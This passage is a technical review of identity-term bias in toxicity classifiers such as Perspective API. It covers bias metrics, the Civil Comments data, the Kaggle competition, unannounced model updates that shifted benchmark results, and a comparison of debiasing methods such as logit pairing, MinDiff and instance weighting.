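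These gaps can detect a shift too small to make any harmless comment score higher than a toxic one. In a simulation of such a shift, Borkan and colleagues got AUCs of at least 0.99 and gaps of 0.42. They leave developers to decide whether the shift is a problem, which surely depends on the threshold. If harmless comments about a group all scored 0.5, other harmless comments 0.1 and toxic ones 0.9, the three AUCs would be perfect, yet a site with a threshold of 0.4 would flag every harmless comment about the group. However, the gaps measure how often one score is higher than another, but not by how much. In another simulation, where the subgroup's scores were more spread out but had the same centre, none of the five measures detected the difference.

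### The two versions on template sentences

Borkan and colleagues ran both versions of Perspective on the template sentences from the 2018 study. BPSN AUC improved greatly for the three worst terms. This table shows their BPSN AUC and the gap for harmless sentences.

| Term | BPSN AUC, TOXICITY@1 | BPSN AUC, TOXICITY@6 | Harmless gap, TOXICITY@1 | Harmless gap, TOXICITY@6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
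| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| heterosexual | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
| bisexual | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| queer | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| black | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| straight | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.26 | −0.17 |

A BPSN AUC of 0.43 is worse than chance. The first version usually scored a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" higher than a toxic sentence about some other group. Subgroup AUC for the same word was 0.98, so the model separated hateful from friendly sentences about homosexual people very well, but it scored both far too high.

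In TOXICITY@6, a harmless "gay" sentence still scored higher than a toxic sentence about another group roughly one time in six. The gaps changed much less than the AUCs, and for "bisexual", "queer" and "black" they grew. Those three terms have high BPSN AUCs in both versions, so a site would notice the higher scores only if it used a low threshold. In the first version, some toxic sentences about straight people scored too low, which gave "straight" a BNSP AUC of 0.94.

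This comparison is weaker evidence about the remedy than the 2018 experiment. It has no control model trained on random extra text, and Jigsaw may have changed other things between the first version and the sixth. Jigsaw's researchers had also used the same test sentences when they developed the remedy.

### Civil Comments

For a harder test, Jigsaw used the public comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that left them in an open archive when it closed in 2017. The comments date from 2015 to 2017 and come from about 50 English-language news sites, according to Hugging Face, which hosts a copy.

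Jigsaw paid crowd workers to rate 1.8 million of the comments for toxicity and about 450,000 for the identities they mention. Raters answered questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?" by picking from a list. A person reading the comment would notice references that a word search would miss, such as "same-sex marriage" or "people who do not believe in ...".

| Comments mentioning | Number | Toxic |
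|---|---|---|
| (all comments) | 1,804,875 | 8.0% |
| women | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| men | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| heterosexual people | 1,291 | 22.8% |
| gay or lesbian people | 10,997 | 28.4% |

The imbalance the 2018 study found on Wikipedia therefore also existed on news sites, but was milder. Comments about gay or lesbian people were about three and a half times as likely to be toxic as comments in general, compared with an estimated six times for the word "gay" on Wikipedia. The imbalance was not limited to minorities. In *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, a Stanford student project, Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) found that 14.9% of comments mentioning any identity were toxic, compared with 6.8% of those mentioning none. These shares may not describe news sites exactly, because Jigsaw used earlier models to select some of the comments for identity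 labelling.

The same project shows why a ratio of error rates can mislead. Its simplest classifier, a logistic regression on word frequencies, wrongly flagged 3% of harmless comments that mentioned an identity and 1% of those that didn't. Reichert and colleagues then rebalanced the training data so that toxic and harmless comments, with and without identities, were equally common. The two rates rose to 10% and 6%. The ratio fell from about 3 to 1.7, even though harmless comments that mentioned an identity became about three times as likely to be flagged.

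### The two versions on real comments

On Civil Comments, Borkan and colleagues found more bias in both versions of Perspective than the templates had shown. For comments under 100 characters, TOXICITY@6 did better than TOXICITY@1 on most groups and measures. Across comments of all lengths, the scores changed much less, and the team suggested that the remedy might not have carried over to longer comments. Jigsaw had added most of its extra text at short lengths, where the imbalance was worst, so if that text caused the improvement, short comments would be expected to improve most.

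The results for individual groups are consistent with this. Scores for short comments mentioning black or Asian people did not improve, and Jigsaw had added no harmless text for those groups. But black people were among the three groups with the most bias on real comments, alongside gay or lesbian people and Jewish people. The toxic share for "black" in the 2018 word counts was close to the average, so the counts were a poor guide to bias for this word, as they had been for "bisexual".

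TOXICITY@1 separated toxic from harmless template sentences about gay people almost perfectly, but on short real comments about gay or lesbian people, its scores for toxic and harmless comments overlapped almost entirely. Lowering every score for the group by the same amount would have fixed the template results but not this overlap, because the model had not learned to distinguish the real comments. TOXICITY@6 gave the harmless comments somewhat lower scores, but Vasserman concluded that for short comments "bias still exists".

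All these measurements assume that the labels are right. The raters followed the same published guidelines that Jigsaw used for Perspective's own training data. If the raters tended to mark harmless remarks about gay people as toxic, a model that did the same would get a good BPSN AUC.

### The 2019 Kaggle competition

Jigsaw then ran a public contest on the problem through Kaggle, Google's machine-learning competition site. Competitors trained models on 1,804,874 comments from the Civil Comments dataset, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* lists two test sets of 97,320 comments each. The score gave equal weight to four numbers: the overall AUC and the averages of subgroup AUC, BPSN AUC and BNSP AUC across nine identities.

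$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{AUC}_{\text{overall}} + \tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{3} M_k, \qquad M_k = \left(\frac{1}{9}\sum_{g=1}^{9} m_{g,k}^{\,-5}\right)^{-1/5}$$

Here m with subscripts g and k is the value of bias measure k for identity g. The power of −5 gives the lowest-scoring groups more weight in the average. If eight identities have a BPSN AUC of 0.95 and the ninth has 0.70, the ordinary average is 0.92, but this formula gives 0.89. Competitors could therefore gain more by improving the score for their worst group than by improving the rest.

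The nine identities were male, female, gay or lesbian, Christian, Jewish, Muslim, black, white, and people with a psychiatric or mental illness. "Bisexual" and "transgender" had been near the top of the 2018 chart of false positives, but neither was among the nine, so ignoring them did not lower a competitor's score on the bias measures.

More than 3,000 teams took part. According to Vasserman, the winners used BERT, a language model that Google had pretrained on a large body of text, and weighted training comments differently according to the identities in them. The scores were very close. CLIST's *Standings Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* (2019) lists fourth place at 0.947, 208th at 0.942 and 1,034th at 0.934. Packt's *Transformer-based solution* reports 0.943 for a single small BERT model and 0.947 for a late entry that combined several large models and would have reached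 the top ten. Anyone who started from a good pretrained model could evidently score nearly as well as the leaders, and more elaborate methods added less than 0.005.

It is harder to tell how fair the winning models were. A score of 0.947 could come from a model with an overall AUC of 0.97 and a mediocre BPSN AUC for one group, or from a model with more even results. Borkan and colleagues had proposed a suite of measures because a single number hides this difference, but the competition needed a single score to rank entries.

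### A new model for other languages

On 9 December 2021, Jigsaw added ten languages to Perspective with a new kind of model. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes a single network that handles all ten. It reads raw bytes of text, so it has no fixed vocabulary and copes better with misspellings. Lees and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller version on Civil Comments. It correctly classified 94.2% of all test comments and 82.6% of those in the identity group where it was least accurate, compared with 92.2% and 56.0% for an older baseline.

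For other languages, native speakers wrote new template sentences, which yielded about two million sentences once the blanks were filled. Most values of the three AUCs were above 0.7. But for the Korean and Japanese words for "homosexual", BPSN AUC was 0.5 or lower, about the same as for the English word in TOXICITY@1. Lees and colleagues concluded that the model still needed explicit debiasing. Developers evidently can't assume that a fix in one language will hold in another, even when they know which word to check.

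### Scores that changed without notice

In 2019 researchers could compare two numbered versions of Perspective, but by 2026 the service exposed no version identifier. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but warned that it couldn't notify users of every update.

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured how Perspective's retraining affected published results. They used RealToxicityPrompts, a set of about 100,000 sentence openings from the web that researchers use to test whether a language model will continue them with toxic text. Its creators had scored it with Perspective by September 2020. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same text in February 2023, the number of toxic openings fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, though the paper's text gives 49%. Only 232 openings moved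 from harmless to toxic.

They then rescored text from 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that had been running for about six months. The share of outputs rated toxic changed for 13 models, which changed 24 places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd, although its text was the same. For UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, the main toxicity figure fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, and the researchers found no announcement that would explain the drop.

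The new scores may well have been more accurate. If Jigsaw had continued to remove false positives on group names, the lower scores would have been correct for some of those ten thousand openings. Pozzobon and colleagues didn't separate out the openings that mention a group, so their figures don't show whether this happened. But a study that compared a new language model scored in 2023 with an old one scored in 2020 would have credited the new model with an improvement that came from changes to Perspective.

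### One tool as target and yardstick

Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 tested it against other classifiers and 18 critiqued it. The other 140 used it as a tool: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion and 29 to filter training text.

Using Perspective both to label data and to evaluate models can hide its errors. Suppose it wrongly flags 30 of 100 harmless comments about gay people, and a researcher uses its output as the labels for a new dataset. A classifier that copies Perspective's mistakes will match all 100 labels, while one that correctly labels every comment harmless will match only 70 and appear much worse. Hartmann and colleagues describe this circularity in RealToxicityPrompts and DExperts. DExperts, a method for steering language models away from toxic text, was trained on labels derived from Perspective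 and then evaluated with Perspective. Companies also used the service to remove text before training, so the same errors could affect both what a language model learned and how researchers judged it afterwards.

The evidence for the loop as a whole is partly circumstantial. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on qualitative evidence and their survey of papers, and did not measure how much errors grew along the way. They also note that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw published its training data and its own bias tests, which most commercial competitors never did.

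Borkan and colleagues tested Perspective using human labels and sentences whose meaning was plain, so their results didn't depend on Perspective's own scores for the correct answers. Their figures remain good evidence about TOXICITY@1 and TOXICITY@6. Later findings are harder to use. A study that reports high scores for group names in 2021, for example, describes a model that nobody outside Jigsaw can identify, and a lower score in 2024 could reflect a targeted repair, new training data or a different architecture. Outsiders also can't trace the cause of a disparity, because Jigsaw didn't document who its annotators were. Results are least reliable when Perspective was the only measure of toxicity. A language model with a low toxicity score might produce politer text than other models, or it might just mention gay people and Muslims less often.

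### Closure on 31 December 2026

At its peak Perspective handled 500 million requests a day. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says the service will stay active until 31 December 2026 and that Jigsaw will not directly help users move to an alternative. It says the service is closing because AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen.

Researchers who switch from Perspective to Detoxify or OpenAI's moderation service would keep some of its problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data from Jigsaw's three Kaggle contests, and its documentation includes a warning about bias against vulnerable minorities. Like Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service is free, and its operator can change the model without changing the model's name.

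Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines. In the meantime, they have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, collected between 22 May and 28 August 2026. Each score has a date instead of a version number. The archive covers Civil Comments and the 2018 template sentences, so anyone can calculate BPSN AUC for the service's last months and compare it with the 2019 figures. The comparison won't be exact for the templates, because the archived set has 89,483 rows and the original study counted 77,000 sentences. After the shutdown, researchers won't be able to get Perspective scores for sentences outside the archive, such as a counterfactual pair with a term nobody had thought to test.

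## Debiasing by changing the training: word swaps, penalties and weights

Jigsaw's remedy required extra harmless text for each affected group and language, and it seemed to do little for longer comments. From 2018, researchers looked for ways to make a classifier rely less on group names without collecting new comments. Some methods alter copies of the existing comments, some add a penalty to the loss, and others change how much each comment counts. Most of the original experiments used small networks or BERT, and all predate today's large language models.

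### Swapping one group's name for another

Garg and colleagues trained a baseline classifier on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments. It gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. They argued that a classifier should usually score such a counterfactual pair alike, and called this property counterfactual token fairness (a token is roughly a word). A classifier f has it, for a given list of identity terms, if

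$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \varepsilon$$

for every text x and every version x′ that swaps one listed term for another. The tolerance ε is a small number that the developer chooses. To compare classifiers, the team averaged the difference over many pairs and called the result the gap.

They tried three ways to close the gap. One, blindness, replaces every listed term with the same placeholder, so the classifier can detect that a comment mentions a group but not which one. Another, augmentation, adds copies of the training comments with the terms swapped and the labels unchanged. A developer could augment a reward model's preference pairs in the same way.

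Counterfactual logit pairing changes the loss instead. A logit, g(x), is the classifier's raw output before the function σ turns it into a score. For each training comment with an identity term, the method picks a random swapped version and penalises the difference between the two logits:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_x J\big(f(x), y\big) + \lambda \sum_x |g(x) - g(x')|$$

J is the ordinary loss for a comment with label y, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Scores of 0.98 and 0.02 correspond to logits of 3.9 and −3.9, which differ by 7.8. The ordinary loss for giving a harmless comment a score of 0.98 is 3.9. With λ at 1, the penalty for the difference between the two versions is therefore twice the loss from the false positive.

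The team used 35 terms in training and held others back to test whether the improvement carried over. This table shows the gaps on short harmless comments from another forum, and the scores for the original pair.

| Method | Gap, training terms | Gap, held-back terms | "Some people are gay" | "Some people are straight" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Blindness | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
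| Augmentation | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Logit pairing (λ = 5) | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Blindness and logit pairing both closed the gap for the training terms, but blindness did it partly by raising the toxicity score of the "straight" sentence. At a threshold of 0.5, the blind classifier would flag both sentences. Its placeholder scored 0.54 on its own, presumably because it replaced "gay" in so many abusive comments. Under logit pairing, group names on their own scored 0.12 on average.

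Augmentation barely helped, and on harmless template sentences it widened the gap from 0.180 to 0.226. No method did much for terms that weren't in the training data, and even logit pairing reduced the gap on those terms by only a sixth. Overall accuracy hardly changed, with an AUC between 0.962 and 0.964 for every method.

A swap can also produce nonsense if a text refers to a group more than once. If "Christians" becomes "Jews" in "Christians go to church", "church" has to change too. *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) extends the method to texts with several identity terms by changing them together.

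### Insults that depend on the name

Some counterfactual pairs, which Garg and colleagues call asymmetric counterfactuals, should not score alike. "That's so gay" is a common insult, but "That's so straight" is not. A remark about greed may repeat an old stereotype if it is about Jewish people but mean very little if it is about Methodists. A classifier that has to score both versions alike must either miss the insult or flag the harmless version.

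To see how much asymmetry mattered, the researchers looked at toxic comments that contained identity terms and were caught by only one of the two classifiers. The baseline alone caught 83, and the logit-pairing classifier alone caught 20. One of the researchers judged 27 of the 83 to be asymmetric and none of the 20, so asymmetry explains about a third of the comments that logit pairing lost. Many of the rest may be borderline comments that the baseline had flagged mainly because of the identity term.

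Applying the penalty only to harmless comments, where asymmetric pairs should be rarer, didn't preserve the gap on toxic comments, which still fell from 0.241 to 0.029. This happened because the penalty made the embeddings of identity terms more similar, and a network that represents "gay" and "straight" almost identically can't treat them differently in an insult. The average similarity between the embeddings of two identity terms rose from 0.25 in the baseline to 0.81, on a scale where 1 means that they point in the same direction.

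### Edits that change the label

Researchers also use the word "counterfactual" for a different kind of training example. An editor changes a sexist tweet just enough that it is no longer sexist, and the developer trains on both versions with opposite labels. Earlier studies found that such edits help classifiers perform better on text from new sources. *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022) checked whether these edits also cause false positives.

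They trained BERT with and without the edited examples. They tested it on tweets that all contained gender words or identity terms, and on HateCheck, a public suite of 3,728 short test cases for hate-speech classifiers.

| Task and test | False positive rate, without edits | False positive rate, with edits | Missed abuse, without edits | Missed abuse, with edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism, tweets | 16% | 37% | 64% | 33% |
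| Hate speech, tweets | 36% | 43% | 44% | 24% |
| Sexism, HateCheck | 32% | 49% | 57% | 41% |
| Hate speech, HateCheck | 24% | 8% | 35% | 13% |

False positives rose in three of the four cases. Edits such as changing "Women can't drive" to "Some people can't drive" could cause this. The two sentences have opposite labels and differ only in the reference to women, so the classifier learns that "women" is what makes a sentence sexist. When a word is swapped but the label stays the same, the classifier instead learns that the word doesn't determine the label. Sen and colleagues found that edits to the identity or gender word itself tended to produce the most false positives, and that mixing them with other edits, such as adding a negation, reduced the problem.

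In the same three cases the classifier also missed less abuse, as we would expect if the threshold had simply been lowered. We can't tell from error rates alone whether the classifier became more likely to flag text in general or reacted more strongly to group names. Either way, a harmless tweet about women would be more than twice as likely to be flagged. The exception in the last row is a real improvement, because both kinds of error fell. One sentence that only the classifier with edits got right was "I absolutely adore Muslims".

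### Penalising the importance of a name

*Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (Kennedy, Jin and colleagues, 2020) uses posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, and from the white supremacist forum Stormfront. A BERT classifier trained on such posts flagged a New York Times sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa that contained the word "black". Deleting all the group names would prevent this, but the classifier would then miss posts that are hateful only because of whom they attack.

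Their alternative estimates how much a name contributes to the score and penalises that contribution. The estimate comes from a method called sampling and occlusion:

1. Replace the words near the name with others that a language model considers plausible there.
2. Record the classifier's score s, the logit for "hate" minus the logit for "not hate".
3. Mask the name and record the score again.
4. Repeat with other replacement words and average the drop in the score.

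Varying the neighbouring words removes most of the effect of any particular combination, so the average drop measures the importance of the name by itself. For a word w in a text x, with S as the list of names, the importance φ and the new loss are:

$$\phi(w) = \mathbb{E}\big[s(x) - s(x \setminus w)\big], \qquad \text{loss} = L_{\text{class}} + \alpha \sum_{w \in x \cap S} \phi(w)^2$$

The expectation is over the replacement words, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is 4α if masking "Muslim" lowers the score by 2 on average, and 0.25α if the average drop is 0.5. A classifier can keep this penalty small and still react strongly to "Muslim" together with a dehumanising word.

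The team picked the list's 25 terms from the words with the highest weights in a simple linear classifier. To measure false positives, they used 12,500 New York Times articles that contained those terms and assumed that none was hate speech. The table gives results for training on Gab. F1, a common summary of accuracy, is high only if a classifier finds most of the hateful posts and is usually right when it flags one.

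| Method | Hateful posts found | F1 | News articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 67% | 67.9 | 22% |
| BERT, names deleted | 60% | 63.4 | 10% |
| BERT with penalty, α = 0.1 | 69% | 69.5 | 17% |
| BERT with penalty, α = 1 | 69% | 66.7 | 10% |

With the stronger penalty, the classifier wrongly flagged as few articles as the one with deleted names and found more of the hateful posts. The share of flagged articles varied by several points between training runs, so the drop from 22% to 17% is much less certain than the drop to 10%.

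Zhao, Zhang and Hopfgartner (2021), in *SS-BERT*, objected that a classifier shouldn't just learn to ignore group names, because they are sometimes useful evidence. They noticed that BERT's false positives on comments with identity terms were often factual statements, while the comments it flagged correctly contained more opinion. Their model adds a token to each comment with a subjectivity score from TextBlob, a free tool. The model can use that token only if the comment contains one of the 25 terms.

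The effect was small. On average, false positives fell from 227 to 214 on one set of tweets and from 750 to 738 on Wikipedia comments, while missed abuse rose by three tweets and two comments. Only 4% of those tweets and 6% of the Wikipedia comments contained a listed term, so there was little room for improvement. Subjectivity is also only a rough guide to abuse. TextBlob gave a tweet about buying black jelly beans for the children a subjectivity score of 0.74 out of 1, and the model flagged it. The model may also wrongly flag people who write about their own identity, since a statement like "I'm proud to be gay" is subjective.

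Zhao and colleagues also re-ran the sampling-and-occlusion penalty on their four datasets. F1 rose slightly on two, stayed level on one, and fell from 0.768 to 0.755 on Wikipedia comments, the largest set.

### Spreading a word's attention

Both of these methods need a list of names. Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues (2022), in *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists*, tried to do without one. BERT represents each word by mixing in information from the other words in the text, and its attention weights determine how much each of them contributes. If "girl" gives almost all its weight to itself, its representation contains little about the context. Entropy measures how evenly word i spreads its weights a over the words j:

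$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \log a_{ij}$$

In a four-word text, weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17, and four equal weights have the maximum of 1.39. (The method first rescales the weights, which brings these two values much closer together.) The new loss subtracts the average entropy H of each layer ℓ of the network:

$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{class}} - \alpha \sum_{\ell} H^{\ell}$$

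Training can now lower the loss by making every word draw on more of its context, whether or not the word names a group.

The team compared the entropy term with plain BERT and with the sampling-and-occlusion penalty. On template sentences about women, BPSN AUC was 0.67 for plain BERT, 0.75 with the entropy term and 0.77 with the penalty. But the penalty cut F1 on ordinary tweets from 70 to 57, and the entropy term didn't lower it. When the team removed "woman" and "women" from the penalty's list, the penalty's BPSN AUC fell back to 0.67. On a set of tweets about many different groups, the penalty lowered BPSN AUC from plain BERT's 0.67 to 0.56, while the entropy term raised it to 0.71.

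With the entropy term, BERT ranked the template sentences better than plain BERT did, but at its own threshold it would be useless on text like this. In the tweets about many groups, 88% of the training examples were hateful, and the published scores imply that the classifier flagged roughly nine in ten of the harmless template sentences. Its F1 for the hateful class was 67.5, while flagging every sentence would have given 66.7. On Italian template sentences, every version of BERT had AUCs below 0.5, so those results don't show that the entropy term worked there either.

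Entropy may be more useful for finding problem words. The team used an ordinary BERT classifier to list the words with the lowest average entropy in its training data. For the tweets about women, the list included "girls" and "trying" as well as insults. This partly achieves the automatic search that Dixon and colleagues had hoped for. However, for the tweets about many groups, the list was mostly slurs, and no neutral group name made the top ten.

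### MinDiff

Google developed another penalty, MinDiff, for its own products. It penalises any difference between the score distributions of harmless training examples from two groups (Prost, Qian and colleagues, 2019, *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*). It compares real texts instead of swapped ones, so it creates no odd sentences, and it does not apply to abusive texts.

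$$\text{loss} = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\text{MMD}(A, B), \qquad \text{MMD}(A,B) = \overline{k(a,a')} - 2\,\overline{k(a,b)} + \overline{k(b,b')}$$

A and B are the scores of the harmless texts from the two groups, and the bars stand for averages over all pairs. MMD is short for maximum mean discrepancy. The function k measures how close two scores are:

$$k(u,v) = e^{-(u-v)^2/l^2}$$

k equals 1 for identical scores and drops towards 0 as they move apart. How fast it drops depends on l, which the team set to 0.1. Suppose each group has one harmless comment. If the comments score 0.1 and 0.9, k for the pair is practically 0 and MMD is 1 − 0 + 1 = 2. If they score 0.10 and 0.15, k is 0.78 and MMD is 0.44, and if they score the same, MMD is 0. With many comments, the same calculation compares the two whole distributions of scores. An earlier version of MinDiff penalised only the correlation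 between group and score.

The public test used census data instead of comments. A network predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, and its false positive rates for men and women differed by 12 percentage points. MMD brought the difference below 1 point and kept accuracy above 83%, compared with 84.5% at the start. The correlation version never brought the difference below 2 points, and accuracy fell as low as 65%. In an unnamed Google product, harmless items from the protected group were 5.22 times as likely to be flagged as those from the majority with the correlation version, and 2.82 times as likely with MMD.

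MinDiff doesn't require a word list, but it does require some examples whose group is known. In *Mitigating Unfair Bias in ML Models with the MinDiff Framework*, Prost and Beutel (2020) write that a small sample of these is enough, and that Google had used the method in several classifiers that moderate content. Their example groups comments by the users who wrote them. To reduce identity-term bias, a developer would instead group comments by whom they mention.

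Veldanda, Brugere and colleagues (2022) found in *Fairness via In-Processing in the Over-parameterized Regime* that, in tests on images, MinDiff helped small networks but did almost nothing for large ones. A very large network can fit its training data perfectly, which leaves no errors for either group in training. MinDiff's penalty then has almost nothing to act on, even if the network still treats the groups differently on new data. MinDiff did help large networks when the researchers stopped training early or kept the ordinary loss from falling to zero. They didn't test text, but a developer who fine-tunes a large language model on a few thousand comments could easily run into the same problem.

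### Weighting the examples

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, left the comments and the network alone and changed only how much each comment counts. In the Wikipedia data of Dixon and colleagues, they found that 57.4% of the 868 comments containing "gay" were toxic, compared with 9.6% of all comments. (The estimate from the published word frequencies was 58%.) Each comment gets the weight

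$$w = \frac{Q(y)}{P(y \mid z)}$$

where Q(y) is the overall share of comments with label y, and P(y|z) is the share among comments with the same identity terms z. A toxic comment with "gay" gets a weight of 0.096 / 0.574, or 0.17, and a harmless one gets 0.904 / 0.426, or 2.12. The 498 toxic comments then count as 83 and the 370 harmless ones as 785. The weighted toxic share is 9.6%, the same as for all comments, and the word "gay" by itself no longer predicts the label. In practice the team estimated P(y|z) with a simple classifier that used the length of the comment as well as its identity terms.

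They also proved that weighted training is equivalent, on average, to training on data from a world in which abuse is unrelated to group names. The proof assumes that the real data differ from that world only in how often each combination of name and label occurs. This is a strong assumption, because abusive comments about gay people may also differ from other abuse in wording and topic.

| Data and method | Equality difference, false positives | Equality difference, false negatives | AUC on ordinary comments |
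|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, baseline | 7.41 | 3.67 | 0.960 |
| Wikipedia, added harmless text | 5.29 | 3.07 | 0.959 |
| Wikipedia, weights | 4.80 | 2.49 | 0.956 |
| Civil Comments, baseline | 3.09 | 3.32 | 0.928 |
| Civil Comments, added harmless text | 0.18 | 3.11 | 0.928 |
| Civil Comments, weights | 0.09 | 2.54 | 0.922 |

The first two rows equal the results of Dixon and colleagues divided by ten, which suggests that their published figures are sums over ten training runs. Weighting did slightly better than adding text on both datasets and needed no new comments. On the Civil Comments version of the test, the false positive rate for all template sentences fell from 3.5% to 0.1%, and the share of missed abuse from 6.8% to 6.1%. AUC on ordinary comments also fell slightly.

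Like adding text, weighting corrects only imbalances that appear in the counts. The word "bisexual" has many false positives but an estimated toxic share of only 3%, so the formula would roughly triple the weight of the toxic comments and slightly reduce the weight of the harmless ones, the opposite of what is needed to reduce false positives. The method also did badly when Attanasio and colleagues applied it to the Italian tweets and to the tweets about many groups. Its F1 scores on template sentences matched those of a classifier that flags everything.

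### Filtering, and the case for better labels

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues tested debiasing methods that had worked well on other language tasks. They trained RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on 86,000 tweets and measured its false positive rate on tweets with ordinary identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim".

One method, LMixin, trains two models together, a simple one on only the suspect words and RoBERTa on the whole tweet. Because the simple model already captures whatever the suspect words can predict, training rewards RoBERTa more for learning other patterns. The developer then discards the simple model. The other methods, AFLite and DataMaps, train on only a third of the tweets. AFLite drops tweets that simple classifiers get right, on the theory that a model can solve these with a shortcut. DataMaps sorts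 tweets into easy, ambiguous and hard by how confidently and consistently a model predicts their labels during training.

| Training | False positive rate, ordinary identity terms | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All tweets | 10.2% | 94.2% |
| LMixin, swear words | 14.0% | 89.7% |
| LMixin, swear words, slurs and identity terms | 11.2% | 90.4% |
| Random third | 9.3% | 94.1% |
| AFLite | 11.3% | 93.9% |
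| DataMaps, ambiguous third | 7.4% | 94.3% |
| DataMaps, hard third | 6.3% | 94.5% |
| DataMaps, easy third | 5.9% | 94.0% |

LMixin and AFLite didn't reduce false positives on group names. Training on the hard and ambiguous tweets did, without lowering accuracy. But training on the easy tweets gave the lowest false positive rate of all, even though identity terms were more strongly linked to toxicity in them than in the full data. Weakening that link in the data therefore doesn't guarantee a less biased model, and a model can become less biased without it.

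For slurs and other possibly offensive names, including reclaimed ones, the false positive rate was 85.7% with ordinary training, and most of the methods did not change it. This result appears to depend on very few tweets, since 85.7% is 12 out of 14 and the other percentages also fit a test set with 14 harmless tweets of this kind. It is plausible that the methods fail on these words, but this is weak evidence that they do.

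Zhou and colleagues concluded from experiments on dialect that correcting the labels works better than debiasing a model trained on bad ones. They had GPT-3 rewrite tweets in African American English into white-aligned English, and changed a tweet's label from toxic to harmless if a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, which changed 954 of 8,260 labels. The false positive rate on tweets in the dialect fell from 16.8% to 12.7%, a larger drop than any automatic debiasing method produced, though the researchers warned against using such translations in practice. Relabelling would do much less for the Wikipedia comments, because Google's audit had found that the toxic labels on comments with identity terms were correct.

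### Comparing the methods

The original experiments used different data and tests, so their results can't be ranked directly. The methods do differ clearly in what they require and where they fail.

| Method | Needs a word list? | Effect on missed hate | Terms outside the list | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding or deleting names | Yes | More missed | No benefit | Very low |
| Swapped copies | Yes | Little change in differences between groups | Very little benefit | Larger training set, some nonsense sentences |
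| Logit pairing | Yes | More missed, partly asymmetric insults | Small benefit | One extra text per comment, tuning λ |
| Sampling and occlusion | Yes | Slightly less missed on Gab | Benefit lost when key terms were missing | Many extra calculations per name, unstable results |
| SS-BERT | Yes | Almost no change | No benefit | A subjectivity tool |
| Attention entropy | No | About 15% less missed | Covers every word | Low, but check the threshold |
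| MinDiff | No, but needs group labels | Not reported for hate speech | Not tested | Some labelled examples, tuning |
| Instance weights | Yes, or group labels | Slightly less missed on templates | Not tested | Very low, small loss of AUC |
| DataMaps filtering | No | Not reported separately | Covers every word | One extra training run |

A developer with reliable group labels could reasonably start with instance weights, because they take little effort to add or undo. Logit pairing gives the most direct control over counterfactual pairs, but it is a poor choice when the main concern is missing attacks on a particular group. Methods that don't use a list of terms aren't affected by terms missing from one, but the developer still needs some kind of list to test the result.

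### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, retested several of these methods on Civil Comments, and none improved every measure. For example, training BERT on swapped copies cut the average change in score after a swap from 3.2 to 0.5 points for comments about black or white people. But the difference between the two groups' false positive rates rose from 0.5 to 5.9 points, and the difference in missed abuse rose from 10 to 18 points. Garg and colleagues had warned that this could happen. Real comments about different groups say different things, so a classifier can score every comment and its swapped copy alike and still make more mistakes on real comments about one group.

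Attention entropy had little effect in the same test. It lowered the disparity in false positives for religion from 5.8 to 5.0 and slightly raised it for race and gender. But Wang and colleagues found that penalizing the importance a model gives to identity terms, the idea behind sampling and occlusion, can reduce bias. They tested for bias by race, gender and religion, so the results don't cover "gay", the word that started this research.

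Swapping had mixed results in Dutch as well. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that simple substitutions made a classifier fairer overall, while copies written by a language model did not, even though their Dutch was better. For toxic comments, the gap between counterfactual pairs grew.

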